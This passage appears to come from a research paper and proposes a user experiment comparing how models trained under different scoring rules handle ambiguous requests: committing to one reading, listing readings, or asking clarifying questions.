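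Choosing a scoring rule for systems that serve people would require a second experiment with real users. Researchers would train one model under each of the four approaches, using the same compute and the same requests, including clear ones in their usual proportion. They would then randomly assign users to the models. Before seeing any output, each user would write down what they wanted in enough detail for an expert to check the result.

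The researchers would estimate p, c, r and e by recording how often users ended up with the right result, how often they accepted a wrong one, and how long they spent reading lists and answering questions. The tasks would have to vary in how much harm a wrong answer does, from reporting a figure the user can easily recheck to running a simulated command that deletes records. The experiment should also include the model trained on a single reference with an added instruction to ask when in doubt, since that might achieve much the same result with almost no extra work.

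The formulas predict that committing to one reading will do best when that reading is very likely and mistakes do little harm, and that asking will do best when mistakes do serious harm. The argument for rewarding lists or questions would be much weaker if the model that always commits still gave users the most value on requests where two readings are likely and mistakes do serious harm.
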